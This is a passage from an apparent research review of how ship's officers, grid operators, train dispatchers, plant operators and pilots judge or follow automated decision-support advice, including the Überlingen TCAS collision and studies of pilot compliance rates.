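Unlike the controllers who watched Hawk and Falcon, four ship's officers in Norway had proposals to accept or refuse, each with a short reason. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, asked them to imagine supervising a vessel that steers itself. When the vessel meets other traffic, its collision-avoidance system proposes a manoeuvre, and the supervisor either approves the manoeuvre or takes control.

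The reasons were contrastive explanations, which MAHALO's researchers had suggested for air traffic control. These explain only why the system proposed its manoeuvre rather than the one the officer had in mind.

### How the system picks a manoeuvre and a reason

The system simulates a set of candidate manoeuvres, each of which changes the autopilot's course and speed by a fixed amount. It predicts where the other vessels will go, gives each candidate seven costs and proposes the candidate with the lowest total:

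total cost = f₁ + f₂ + … + f₇

The system's calculation includes seven penalties. One is for collision risk, and two concern the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. The other four are for departing from the planned course or speed, and for changing the course or speed chosen a moment earlier. The system repeats the calculation every five seconds.

To explain a proposal, the system compares it with two alternatives. One is staying on the original route. The other is the cheapest candidate of a particular kind, such as a turn to port (left) or a reduction in speed. The system considers only the costs that are lower for the proposal, and picks the one with the biggest saving:

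chosen cost = the f for which f(alternative) − f(proposal) is largest

There is always at least one such cost unless the totals are tied, because the proposal has the lowest total. The explanation shows the officer the CPA distance if the chosen cost is collision risk, or the rule number if it is a breach of the rules, but not the cost itself.

Suppose another vessel is approaching from starboard (the right) and the officer's own ship has to give way. The system proposes a 30-degree turn to starboard, to pass behind the other vessel. The officer had been considering a 15-degree turn to port. All the costs in this table are invented, and it omits costs that would be zero for all three options.

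| Cost | Proposed: 30° to starboard | Alternative: 15° to port | Original route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 12 | 30 | 90 |
| Breach of the rules | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Departure from planned course | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Change from previous course | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 69 | 115 |

The officer can get two different but correct reasons for the same manoeuvre, depending on the alternative it is compared with. The proposal scores better than the port turn by 25 on the rules and 18 on collision risk, so the officer reads that the port turn would breach Rule 15, which covers crossing vessels. Compared with the original route, the biggest improvement is 78 on collision risk, so the officer sees distances at the closest point of approach (CPA) instead.

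The reason also depends on how heavily the designers weight each cost. If they halved the cost of breaching the rules, the system would still propose the starboard turn over the port turn, but the reason would be collision risk, with a saving of 18 compared with 12.5 for rule breaches.

The port turn is better on the last two costs, by 14 in total, but the explanation leaves this out. The officer gets only the strongest argument for the proposal. This keeps the explanation short but does little to help the officer catch mistakes. If the system failed to detect a fishing boat, it would still find the biggest saving and give an equally tidy reason. The Norwegian study couldn't test this because the simulated system knew the exact position of every vessel.

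### Sixteen decisions

All four participants held or had previously held a management-level deck officer's certificate. They watched videos of four simulated encounters on a ferry route in calm conditions. Their own vessel was a fast, highly manoeuvrable boat 8 metres long, and the other vessels travelled in straight lines. The officers could pause and rewind the videos, although the researchers reminded them that such decisions are urgent in practice.

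| Trial | Encounter | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One other vessel | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | One other vessel | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | Two vessels, both head-on | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | Two crossing vessels, one with priority over the officer's vessel and one without | 3 | 1 |

The three officers who declined the proposed manoeuvre in the third trial wanted to contact the other vessels and choose a manoeuvre that breached one of the COLREGs. A breach is much less dangerous when everyone nearby has agreed to it. The system applied a penalty for breaking a rule, but it could neither make such an agreement nor take the other crews' consent into account. Comparing the proposal with another turn could not fully address these officers' objection, because their alternative also involved agreeing the turn with the other vessels.

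Three experienced officers declined the proposed manoeuvre, though Jose and colleagues don't report that it would have failed. If it would have worked, their refusals could count against outcome-based acceptance, but the officers had a different solution in mind and could get it only by declining. MAHALO's controllers could adjust a proposed heading, whereas an officer who liked the proposed turn but wanted to call the other vessels first would have had to take over.

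The officer who accepted the proposal in the third trial said that comparing the alternatives had helped with the decision. This officer also accepted the other three proposals, so might have accepted this one even without an explanation. One of the three officers who declined in the third trial also made the only refusal in the fourth, for which Jose and colleagues give no reason.

### Useful explanations that take time to read

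The officers generally rated the explanations as useful for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning. They were less sure they had enough information to accept or decline the manoeuvre. The display lacked some things navigators normally have, such as a full electronic chart, radar plotting tools and a camera view.

The officers' answers about reacting quickly suggested that the explanations added to their workload. One officer paid them little attention in the first encounter because "I could look at the trajectory to understand". Another thought the explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. Jose and colleagues conclude that explanations may work best on request or in complicated encounters. That seems sensible, but they did not directly measure workload or reaction time, and the officers could stop the video at any time.

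The system did not always offer the alternatives that officers had in mind. For simplicity, the researchers had chosen the kind of alternative for each encounter, but three of the four officers would have preferred to choose it themselves. One objected to alternatives that reduced speed, because ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision unless they have to. Participants also suggested alternatives with different CPA distances. MAHALO's controllers had likewise disagreed about how much space to leave.

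### What four people can show

Four people can't tell us how often officers would accept such proposals. Even the unanimous acceptance in the first two trials is compatible with a true acceptance rate as low as 40% among similar officers. For the third trial, the true rate of refusal could be anywhere from 19% to 99%. (These are exact 95% confidence intervals, and they assume that the four were a random sample, which they weren't.)

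The study also can't show whether explanations changed anyone's decision, because every officer saw them in every trial. Testing this would require a comparison group that saw the same manoeuvres without explanations. Jose and colleagues add that the officers may have given the explanations high ratings partly because they were new.

Four people are enough to show designers that a problem exists, because three experienced officers wanted to do something the system could not consider. A larger study would be needed to find out how common such encounters are, and whether officers would still refuse the proposed manoeuvre if the system could contact other ships.

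### The same crossing, with a rule about which way to turn

The best larger study is *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation in collision avoidance* (Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025). Its participants were 26 seafarers, including captains, officers and pilots, and half of the 26 had more than eight years' experience. In a realistic ship simulator, they watched a supposedly autonomous 225-metre bulk carrier avoid a container ship. An experienced operator was actually steering the bulk carrier according to a script.

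The bulk carrier was heading east and the container ship north, so their paths crossed much like those of the two aircraft in the earlier example. However, the COLREGs require the bulk carrier to give way and, if possible, to avoid crossing ahead of the other ship, so officers share a standard solution instead of relying on personal habits as the controllers did.

Participants saw the bulk carrier turn to starboard at the normal time, to port at the normal time, to starboard early, and to starboard at the last feasible moment. It avoided the container ship every time, but participants trusted it significantly more when it turned to starboard at the normal time than when it turned to port (p < .001). Song and colleagues also report lower trust for the early and late turns, but give no separate significance test for either.

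Both the port and starboard turns avoided the collision in the simulation, but seafarers had a safety reason to trust the port turn less. The simulated container ship kept to its course and speed, whereas a real crew might see an unexpected turn, try to get out of the way and make things worse. The British assessor raised a similar objection to aircraft that stayed apart only because nothing went wrong.

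The Norwegian officers who wanted to break a rule planned to talk to the other vessels first, so those crews would have known what was coming. The port turn in the simulator came without any such agreement. This difference helps to reconcile the two studies, since officers in both may have cared less about following the rules exactly than about whether other ships could predict the manoeuvre.

The participants also rated their trust at five stages of each encounter, on a scale from 1 to 7. Average trust fell slightly when the ship began to choose and carry out its manoeuvre, then partly recovered, staying between 3.62 and 3.94 throughout. Participants gave all five ratings after the encounter had ended, when they already knew that the ship had avoided a collision, so they may not have remembered their trust at each stage accurately.

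The participants also only watched and could not decline the port turn, so the study can't show how many would have. A seafarer might trust a ship less for turning the wrong way and still let it finish the turn, since intervening halfway has its own risks.

### When experts have time to judge

*Evaluation Method for Collision and Grounding Avoidance System (Planner)* (Kokubun, 2026) describes how experienced mariners in Japan pass or fail software that plans avoidance manoeuvres. The mariners discuss animations and measurements of simulated encounters, and use a full ship simulator for unclear cases. They fail a planner for breaking regulations or for unacceptably dangerous manoeuvres.

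Several of Kokubun's examples of failure involve two oncoming ships, the situation in which most of the Norwegian officers declined the proposed manoeuvre. In one example, a vessel avoids the first ship in a way that leaves less room to avoid the second. In another, it returns to its original course too soon and enters the second ship's path. An assessor who considers only the first ship can judge both manoeuvres successful.

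All eight assessments that Kokubun lists ended in a pass. They covered four ships, which have since begun commercial voyages using automated navigation, according to The Nippon Foundation (2026). Experienced mariners can evidently approve a machine's manoeuvres when they have time to examine them, but an officer on watch might not approve each one as it came up. The software's developers asked to avoid cases where experts gave different opinions on the same results, which suggests that disagreement was at least a concern.

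### Advice that was nearly always good

In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) asked about decisions more directly in a larger survey, but used still images. About half of the 66 complete responses came from captains and officers of the watch. Respondents first described what they would do in two traffic situations, then saw an assistant's decision and explanation. Most said that these hadn't changed what they intended to do (a median of 2 on a scale from 1 to 5).

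This is weak evidence that they would ignore advice. The assistant was always right and the respondents' own answers were generally correct, so most had little reason to change their plans. Many of the 166 people who opened the survey also did not finish it. Those who finished had a generally positive attitude to technology, but some worried that junior officers would stop learning to judge traffic for themselves. *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) reports that captains and mates in a large Norwegian survey also worried about losing skills and depending too much on automation.

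Fuller displays may encourage that dependence, although in MAHALO they sometimes made controllers less willing to accept advice. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) tested displays of a system's reasoning with nautical students and licensed navigators, and found a tendency towards passive decisions. Participants preferred displays that helped them foresee what would happen next, but the extra information didn't improve every aspect of their situational awareness.

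Time pressure makes supervision harder too. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, 32 people had to take control of simulated vessels within 20 or 60 seconds. They performed worse when they had less time, when they supervised three vessels, and when they had no decision support. Navigators did no better overall than people who played video games. The four officers who had a pause button had a much easier task.

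None of the studies by Jose, Song and Jirak and their colleagues included a manoeuvre designed to fail, so we can't tell from them whether officers would catch one. A planned study described on CORDIS would test this. Ship's officers and technically trained people from outside the profession would supervise an autonomous voyage in a bridge simulator, and the automation would make one deliberately flawed decision.

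## Grid, railway and plant control rooms: several options or one recommendation

Three of the four Norwegian ship's officers declined a manoeuvre because they had another solution in mind, and the system offered them only one option. A tool that offers several solutions might prevent some such refusals. TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has put such a tool in a control room. DB InfraGO, which manages most of Germany's railway lines, gives its train dispatchers specific recommendations instead.

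### Switch, redispatch or wait

*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) describes several remedies an operator can use when a power line is about to overload. She can switch connections inside substations to reroute power, which costs little. She can arrange redispatch, in which some producers are compensated for reducing their output. She can temporarily isolate part of the grid, which relieves the line but leaves less backup. She can also wait, if electricity prices or the weather are likely to solve the problem.

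Operators normally follow the N−1 safety rule, which requires the grid to cope if any single component fails. Any switching has to respect this rule, but isolating part of the grid can mean suspending it temporarily. Suppose two identical parallel lines can each carry 100 megawatts, and together they carry 120. Each is 60% loaded, but if one fails, the other will be at 120%. Koster found that operators sometimes knowingly allow this kind of overload risk for a short time too.

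Waiting can use up the other remedies. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, define a last time to decide for every action:

last time to decide = deadline − time the action needs to take effect

If a line needs relief by 15:00, switching takes 10 minutes and redispatch takes an hour, the operator can decide on switching until 14:50 but on redispatch only until 14:00. An operator who waits until 14:30 to see whether the problem goes away has one remedy fewer. (The times are invented.)

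Koster watched a senior operator deal with a real overload that no forecast had predicted. When the loading reached 110%, the operator prepared a backup plan but held off using it. At 120% he simulated two ways to switch the power elsewhere. Neither relieved the overload enough, and redispatch would have taken too long, so he isolated a section of the grid, accepting the loss of backup. He then arranged redispatch with two producers as a lasting solution. A plant with a declared output of zero had caused the overload by producing 70 megawatts.

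Both rejected options were the operator's own, so we can't tell from this case how he views advice from software. He did judge the options by results, dropping two tidy solutions that failed and choosing one that worked, which operators called "quick and dirty".

### How GridOptions produces a list of plans

GridOptions is meant to prevent overloads. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes its first version, which covered part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations. Operators check the next day's forecast in the evening, and the tool offers them switching plans that specify how the substations are connected at each hour of that day.

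The software first calculates the power flows for every permitted layout and every hour, using a fast approximation. It keeps layouts that stay within the safety limits, favouring those that would work for many hours in a row. Then it looks for the cheapest sequence of layouts through the day, where the cost is a weighted sum:

cost = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + w₄c₄ + w₅c₅

The software tries to minimize five things: the load on the lines in normal operation, the load after a single failure, how often the layout changes during the day, how far it departs from the simplest layout, and how much switching each change requires. There is no correct set of weights for these, so the software draws many sets at random and finds the best plans for each.

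An example with two measures shows why this gives a list of plans instead of a single best one. The plans and scores are invented, and lower scores are better.

| Plan | Highest load after a failure | Load score | Switching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one simple layout all day | 99% | 10 | 0 |
| B: two substations switched in the morning | 91% | 4 | 3 |
| C: three substations switched at different times | 84% | 1 | 8 |

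If w is the weight on load and 1 − w the weight on switching, the penalties for plans A, B and C are 10w, 3 + w and 8 − 7w. Plan A has the lowest penalty when w is below 0.33, B between 0.33 and 0.625, and C above that. An adviser that gave one recommendation would have to choose w for the operator. If she saw all three plans, she could decide that tonight's forecast is unreliable and the extra margin is worth the switching.

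The software groups similar plans and keeps some from each group, leaving 20 to 30 per day. A more accurate simulator, which TenneT already uses in operations, then recalculates the power flows for these plans. The operator sees a table with the highest loads for each hour, the number of substations to switch, and yellow or red cells where a load passes a warning level. She can open any plan to see which lines are heavily loaded and which switches to change.

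Leyli-abadi and colleagues call this approach evaluative AI, because it presents evidence for and against each option and leaves the judgement to the operator. They say it reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. That is plausible, but establishing it would require a comparison with a single recommendation, which the published tests of GridOptions didn't include.

A list of plans also can't protect the operator from an error that all the plans share. If a plant secretly produces 70 megawatts, as in the overload Koster watched, every plan based on the forecast will be wrong about that power. Twenty-five plans based on the same forecast may look like more evidence than one, but the extra plans add no evidence that the forecast is right.

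### Why operators got a short, familiar list

Operators preferred to keep all the connections between a substation's busbars (the conductors that join its lines) closed all day if this was safe. Keeping this default layout is therefore always an alternative to the tool's plans. On one day when the default layout would have caused hours of overload, the tool's plan to switch two substations in the morning would have prevented nearly all of it. Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often reduced the load on congested lines by 10–20%, and that the tool's plans were significantly better than the ones operators often considered.

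Yet the first version in the control room didn't offer the best new plans for each day, because of the computing time and because a fresh set every evening could overload the operators. They have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it on a real grid. The researchers instead gave the operators a fixed shortlist and planned to update it perhaps once a month, after going through new plans with them.

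This counts against the simplest form of outcome-based acceptance, because a plan could solve the overload on paper and still not be ready for the operators to use. But their resistance differs from that of the Irish controllers, who had 15 seconds to accept or refuse a colleague's solution. The grid operators could study an unfamiliar plan in advance, which made it familiar. MUFASA's researchers had proposed to build trust by starting with the controller's own solutions and then introducing different ones. TenneT could instead start with better solutions and make them familiar, because its operators had time and the same substations kept coming up.

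### Eight operators try the tool

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions with its whole user group of eight senior operators. Each did 11 small tasks in the control room, such as finding the overloaded hours and comparing plans. Four completed everything without help, two asked a question near the end, and two needed help more often. The average task success score was 90 out of 100.

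Their trust was more moderate, at 69.2 out of 100. They had little experience with AI tools, disagreed about how much transparency they needed and were neutral about relying on them, but they thought AI could help with their work.

The scores for usability (91.7) and workload (0, the lowest possible) are very good, but they come from only three operators. The researchers chose two of the three because they had done best in the first round, so that unfamiliarity with the tool wouldn't affect the results. That is a reasonable way to test how the tool works for people who know it, but it makes the scores a poor guide to how the whole group felt. The test sessions were also calm, with no emergency to deal with.

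The three operators followed almost exactly the sequence the designers had expected. They looked at the default plan, found the overload, compared alternatives and opened the details. Sometimes they skipped the last step, viewing a drawing of the exact switches to change, because they already knew which ones. This saves time, and it is possible because the plans come from a fixed shortlist that operators can learn. But they could miss a change if a monthly update altered one switch in a familiar plan.

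Viebahn and colleagues didn't include any poor plans, so the test can't show whether operators would have noticed one. They also don't report how many plans operators chose or rejected, or why. Such counts would be harder to interpret than an acceptance rate in air traffic control, because an operator who picks one of 25 plans passes over 24, though she may think ten of those are good. Researchers could ask operators for their own plan first, then record whether they switch to one from the list. They could also include a plan that looks good in the summary table but fails in the details.

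Koster observed two half shifts and spoke to four operators, which gives a rough and incomplete picture of everyday use. The operators consulted GridOptions, one of many systems on their desks, to compare its options with their own judgement. They checked forecasts against live measurements, weather, prices and maintenance schedules before deciding, because they bear the responsibility. During an overload they had no time for this, and sometimes watched only the display of line loads.

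### Fewer options when time is short

A long list suits an evening check, when the operator can spend time on it. It would be much less welcome with an overloaded line and an alarm sounding. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, propose to change what the software offers as the problem gets closer:

| Time before the problem | What the operator and software aim for | Why |
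|---|---|---|
| A day ahead | Groups of plans for different forecasts | Much uncertainty, plenty of time |
| Later the same day | A set of plans to use in stages | Some uncertainty, some time |
| Now | A single plan | Little uncertainty, very little time |

In the proposed design, the operator can also set conditions. After a sudden failure, she might ask for a solution in one region that takes less than five minutes. When planning for the next day, she might fix the layout of one substation and have the software work out the rest. GridOptions doesn't allow this, so an operator who likes most of a plan can't tell the tool what to change and get a new one.

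This design is a sensible response to the limited control operators had in the earlier studies. The Norwegian officers could only approve a manoeuvre or take over, and MAHALO's Italian controllers could change a heading but not the choice of aircraft. An operator who sets the conditions first has less reason to reject the result. But her conditions may also rule out a better plan that she would never have thought of. The design exists only as scenarios and sketches, so nobody knows yet how operators would use it.

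### Recommendations that need a phone call

German train dispatchers already get fast recommendations about specific trains. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes a system that looks for ways to reduce the total delay at passenger stops, taking train priorities into account. It can recommend a different order of trains, another track or another line. A typical recommendation is for a fast train running three minutes late to overtake a slower one at the next station.

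The system has 60 seconds to solve all the conflicts in its area together, usually for the next 20 minutes of traffic. It often can't find the best plan in that time, but it can calculate a lower limit on the weighted delay any plan would cause. For instance, if its plan causes 110 minutes of weighted delay and no plan could cause less than 100, the gap is at most 10/110, or about 9%. The system forwards only plans within 10% of the best possible. DB InfraGO chose this method over pure machine learning partly because the company must treat train companies equally and be able to show that it does.

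A dispatcher still can't check that figure by looking at one recommendation. Holding a punctual train may seem wrong by itself and make sense only because it clears the way for two others. If the dispatcher accepts one part of the plan and refuses the next, the benefit may disappear. Presenting a joint solution as separate pieces of advice has this disadvantage, although the next calculation can start from whatever the dispatcher did.

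The recommendations appear in a separate window. A dispatcher reads one, finds the trains in the main control system and decides whether the recommendation is reasonable. Then she phones the signal setter, who controls the signals and points locally. Zieger and Richta report that this procedure leads to recommendations not being carried out, especially when there are many conflicts at once, which is when DB InfraGO wanted the help.

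An acceptance rate would not distinguish dispatchers who think a recommendation is bad from those who agree with it but have no time for the call. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each recommendation could, since a thumbs-up on advice that nobody carried out would suggest that workload was the reason. DB InfraGO collects this feedback anonymously. Zieger and Richta don't give the totals and say only that the system has received a lot of positive feedback and some valuable criticism.

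DB InfraGO plans to move the recommendations into the main control system. The dispatcher would accept or reject each one with a click, and accepted recommendations would go to the signal setter, who could also accept or reject them. The two would need to talk only if they disagreed. This should increase acceptance without changing anyone's opinion of the advice. If it does, some recommendations that operators seemed to distrust went unused because acting on them required a phone call.

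The system was spreading before this change was complete. Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB* lists four busy regions that use the system, which gives new recommendations every minute. DB InfraGO aims for a fully digital process by 2027, according to Railway Gazette's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers*.

### Human trials still to come

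AI4REALNET, a European project that runs from October 2023 to March 2027, could eventually compare these fields. Its partners include the grid operators TenneT and France's RTE, the German and Swiss railways, and Portugal's air traffic control provider. The air traffic case concerns how supervisors split and merge sectors of airspace, not how controllers resolve conflicts.

So far the project has published mostly methods. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* describes a test plan with 12 scenarios and 62 indicators, some of which cover people's trust, workload and experience of using the system. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* says the results will come from two rounds of testing. In spring 2026, CORDIS's list of publications included the GridOptions study with eight operators but no report of trials with operators in the other two fields. *AINETUS*, a February 2026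 presentation by the project's coordinator, Bessa, still listed the integration of the software components as planned for April.

A newer railway paper, *Governed negotiation for human-centric disruption-aware railway dispatching in flatland* (Ließner, Renold and colleagues, 2026), also had no human participants. In its simulations, trains negotiated for track after a disruption. The comparison method ended in gridlock in all five scenarios, and the new method cleared all five. Dispatchers would be able to inspect the reasons for local decisions and adjust settings within limits.

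The planned tests include simulated failures and cyberattacks, mainly to measure how well the AI withstands them and recovers. They could also show how operators react when an action fails, if the researchers record those reactions.

Some of the project's researchers doubt that judging advice is a suitable job for people at all. *Augmented cognition requires a psychologically sound human role* argues that people can't properly supervise an AI that handles more data than they can and uses a model they don't understand, and that they shouldn't have to take responsibility for its recommendations. The researchers want people to take an active part in finding the solution instead.

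The objection is strong when the operator has only the recommendation. It is weaker for GridOptions, because the ordinary grid simulator separately calculates what a switching plan would do, so an operator can check the plan without knowing how the software found it. She does need to know whether the forecast is believable, since a forecast error caused the overload with the undeclared 70 megawatts.

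### Help during a plant upset

In a process plant, one fault can set off many alarms within moments, leaving operators little time to compare options. Researchers tested an AI aid for such situations with 47 participants, tracking them with smartwatches, eye-tracking, process logs and questionnaires. The aid was designed to adapt its advice to the state of the plant and to how well the person was coping. The results suggested that it improved decision support, reduced perceived workload and increased awareness of the plant in the scenarios tested. The researchers thought it could be particularly useful for junior operators in training.

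Awareness could also fall as people come to rely on such an aid. Suppose cooling water fails, a dozen alarms go off, and the aid recommends opening a backup valve. One participant traces the alarms to the cooling system before opening the valve, while another opens it immediately. Both save the plant, and the second probably reports less work. But if the aid had misread a sensor, only the first would have had much chance of noticing.

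Performance scores can't distinguish these two people while the advice is good. Researchers could pause the simulator and ask each of them what had failed and what would happen next, or give them another upset without the aid. The person who had used the advice to understand the plant should manage reasonably well, while the one who had only followed it would have to work out the problem from the alarms.

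## Pilots and collision-avoidance commands: advice that must be followed

Airliners carry TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System) as a last defence in case air traffic control fails to keep them apart. About half a minute before a possible collision, it can command pilots to climb or descend, without giving a reason, and the rules require them to obey. The command is officially called a "resolution advisory", which is misleading because pilots are not allowed to weigh it up as they would other advice. Air traffic controllers, by contrast, are free to refuse an advisory, and grid operators can study one the evening before they need it.

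### Why one crew's response matters to the other

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, explains how TCAS works. The system sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their height. It calculates each aircraft's distance from how long the reply takes, and every second it uses the distance and closing speed to recalculate the time to the closest point of approach.

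At cruising height, crews hear "traffic, traffic" when about 48 seconds remain, and a command such as "climb, climb" at about 35 seconds. They should start to respond within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend", but neither command includes the instruction given to the other crew.

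Suppose two aircraft are level at the same height when the commands come. Allowing five seconds for the pilot to react and about three to build up speed, each can move about 700 feet in the remaining time. If the first crew climbs as instructed, the result depends on the second:

| Second crew's response to "descend" | Vertical distance at the closest point |
|---|---|
| Descends | 1,400 feet |
| Stays level | 700 feet |
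| Climbs | 0 |

If one crew ignores its command while the other obeys, the aircraft gain only half the separation the commands were meant to produce. If the first crew does the opposite of its command, they gain none, and the crew that obeyed would have been safer if it had disobeyed too.

Usually the two crews' responses are compatible. On 10 July 2026, an Iberia Airbus and an Air Europa Boeing were flying towards each other at 36,000 feet near the Canary Islands. According to *TCAS-Alarm über dem Atlantik* (2026), an article on the German site aero.de, the Airbus descended 500 feet after the alarm, the Boeing climbed 400 feet, and both continued safely. Spanish authorities are investigating the incident.

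### Two instructions within seven seconds

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were approaching each other at a right angle, both at 36,000 feet, near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling both, along with a delayed Airbus on another frequency. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict warning, and he was having trouble with the telephones. He told the Tupolev to descend a minute after 21:33:49, the latest time at which the instruction would have kept the aircraft properly separated.

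| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | Crew begins to descend; TCAS commands a climb | TCAS commands a descent, and the pilot obeys |
| 29 | Controller repeats his instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS commands a faster descent |
| 13 | | Crew reports the descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
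| 8 | TCAS commands a faster climb | |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, both still descending, and all 71 people died.

The Tupolev's crew had heard the command. A copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot asked, "Descend?", but the discussion ended when the controller called a second time.

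The BFU suggests that the instructor may have made his decision because he trusted controllers highly, had reservations about letting TCAS override them, or didn't know that the other aircraft would normally get the opposite command. The investigators couldn't tell which reason applied, but they found it understandable that he considered his decision correct.

The controller's instruction had other advantages. It came first, it included a reason (crossing traffic), and the crew was already carrying it out when TCAS contradicted it. A command such as "climb, other aircraft descending" would have given the crew the most important fact, but would have taken longer to hear.

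The crew had noticed the Boeing on their TCAS display more than two minutes before the collision and had then seen it outside. But they couldn't reliably judge its height or direction from its lights in a dark sky, and the controller added to the confusion by telling them it was on their right when it was on their left.

### A rule that left the choice to the pilot

The rules gave the Tupolev's crew conflicting guidance. The operating procedures of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, let pilots use "their best judgement and full authority" to resolve a traffic conflict. Another ICAO document said pilots must avoid manoeuvring against a command, but it mostly contained technical specifications. The Tupolev's manual prohibited such manoeuvres but also described following controllers' instructions as one of the most important ways to avoid collisions. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a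 "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller came first.

Seventeen months earlier, the same contradiction had almost caused a collision over Japan. *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001*, an entry in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, describes how an air traffic control error brought a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 into conflict. The controller told the 747's crew to descend, but its TCAS issued a command to climb. The 747's pilot could see the DC-10's vapour trail and decided that descending would work. According to SKYbrary, he also believed that the controller had taken the DC-10 into account. The DC-10's crew obeyed a TCAS command to descend. The 747's crew avoided the collision with a late manoeuvre that injured 100 people.

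The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) described the contradictory instructions in June 2001, a year before the Überlingen collision in Germany. After that collision, Fullbrook (2002) reported that Japanese investigators wanted ICAO to give collision-avoidance commands priority over controllers' orders.

The BFU asked for the same change in October 2002. It wanted ICAO to require pilots to follow a TCAS command even if a contrary instruction came before, during or after it, unless complying was too dangerous. The international rule now works this way. According to OPSGROUP, a flight operations network, pilots must follow the command unless a greater danger, such as terrain or a stall, threatens the aircraft.

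### How often crews comply

Pilots' compliance with the rule is far from complete. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined 1,176 initial commands that lasted at least eight seconds, using a year of radar data from the busiest part of Europe's airspace. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, provided the data. They judged the responses they could assess by two methods. The first uses only the aircraft's rate of climb or descent eight seconds after the command. The second allows for a five-second reaction and a normal rate of acceleration.

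| Response after eight seconds | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | Not a separate category | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The alarming 34% figure mostly reflects the method used. If an aircraft is descending at 2,100 feet a minute when TCAS issues a command to level off, a pilot who reacts after five seconds and pulls up at the standard rate will still be descending at about 650 feet a minute eight seconds after the command. The first method can count that as flying the wrong way, although the pilot has responded exactly as trained. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, an appeal from the international controllers' and pilots' federations, repeats the 34% figure, as does OPSGROUP.

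The 55% is harder to dismiss. By the second method, crews followed 30% of climb commands and 34% of descend commands, but more than 60% of commands to level off. Crews in level flight, as at Überlingen, did worst, correctly following only 2 of 22 climb commands and none of 16 descend commands. In 24 of these 38 cases, the radar showed no response.

These are small numbers, and many climb commands ended within 12 seconds. But more time didn't help much. Nearly four in five crews whose climb command lasted at least 12 seconds were still responding as they had at eight seconds.

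In close encounters with a single descend command, crews who followed it passed the other aircraft with an average vertical separation of 393 feet, compared with 250 feet for crews who didn't respond. The difference is in the direction expected from the geometry, but five cases with compliance and nine without are too few to estimate reliably how much compliance adds to safety.

### Traffic in sight, and other reasons

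Michalski and Drozdowski didn't investigate why crews failed to comply, but SKYbrary's earlier *TCAS RA Survey*, which covered the five years to 2017, asked pilots for their reasons. The most common was that the pilot had seen or was already avoiding the other aircraft (45% of cases). In another 15%, the command had ended before the pilot could respond.

Some rules in force in 2002 let pilots who could see the other aircraft choose not to follow a command. American guidance allowed this if crews could assure separation by sight. German guidance let them keep to their flight path but told them never to manoeuvre opposite to the command. The 747's pilot over Japan had the DC-10 in sight and still went the wrong way, because he couldn't see what its crew was about to do.

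Pilots' sightings of other aircraft can't explain all the refusals either. Michalski and Drozdowski found that above 29,000 feet, by the first method, about three-quarters of responses to climb and descend commands were too weak. If sightings were the full explanation, compliance should be better at those heights than at low altitude, where aircraft fly more slowly and pilots should find traffic easier to see and judge.

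Sometimes a command seems unnecessary to a pilot because TCAS doesn't take the crew's clearance into account. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet a minute with clearance to stop at 33,000 feet, and another aircraft is level at 34,000. At 32,900 feet, the climbing aircraft is 33 seconds from the other's height, so TCAS may command it to level off, although the pilot already planned to do so 100 feet higher. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common view that pilots often delay their response until they reach the height the controller gave them. This usually works, but TCAS is partly meant to protect against crews mishearing their clearance or climbing past the cleared height.

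Pilots in the survey appear to have disregarded only about 11% of commands, far fewer than the radar study suggests. One reason may be that crews don't always know they have responded incorrectly. EUROCONTROL describes a crew that manoeuvred against a command and learned of it only from the investigation. A pilot who responds too gently may also remember complying.

### Changing the words and reversing the command

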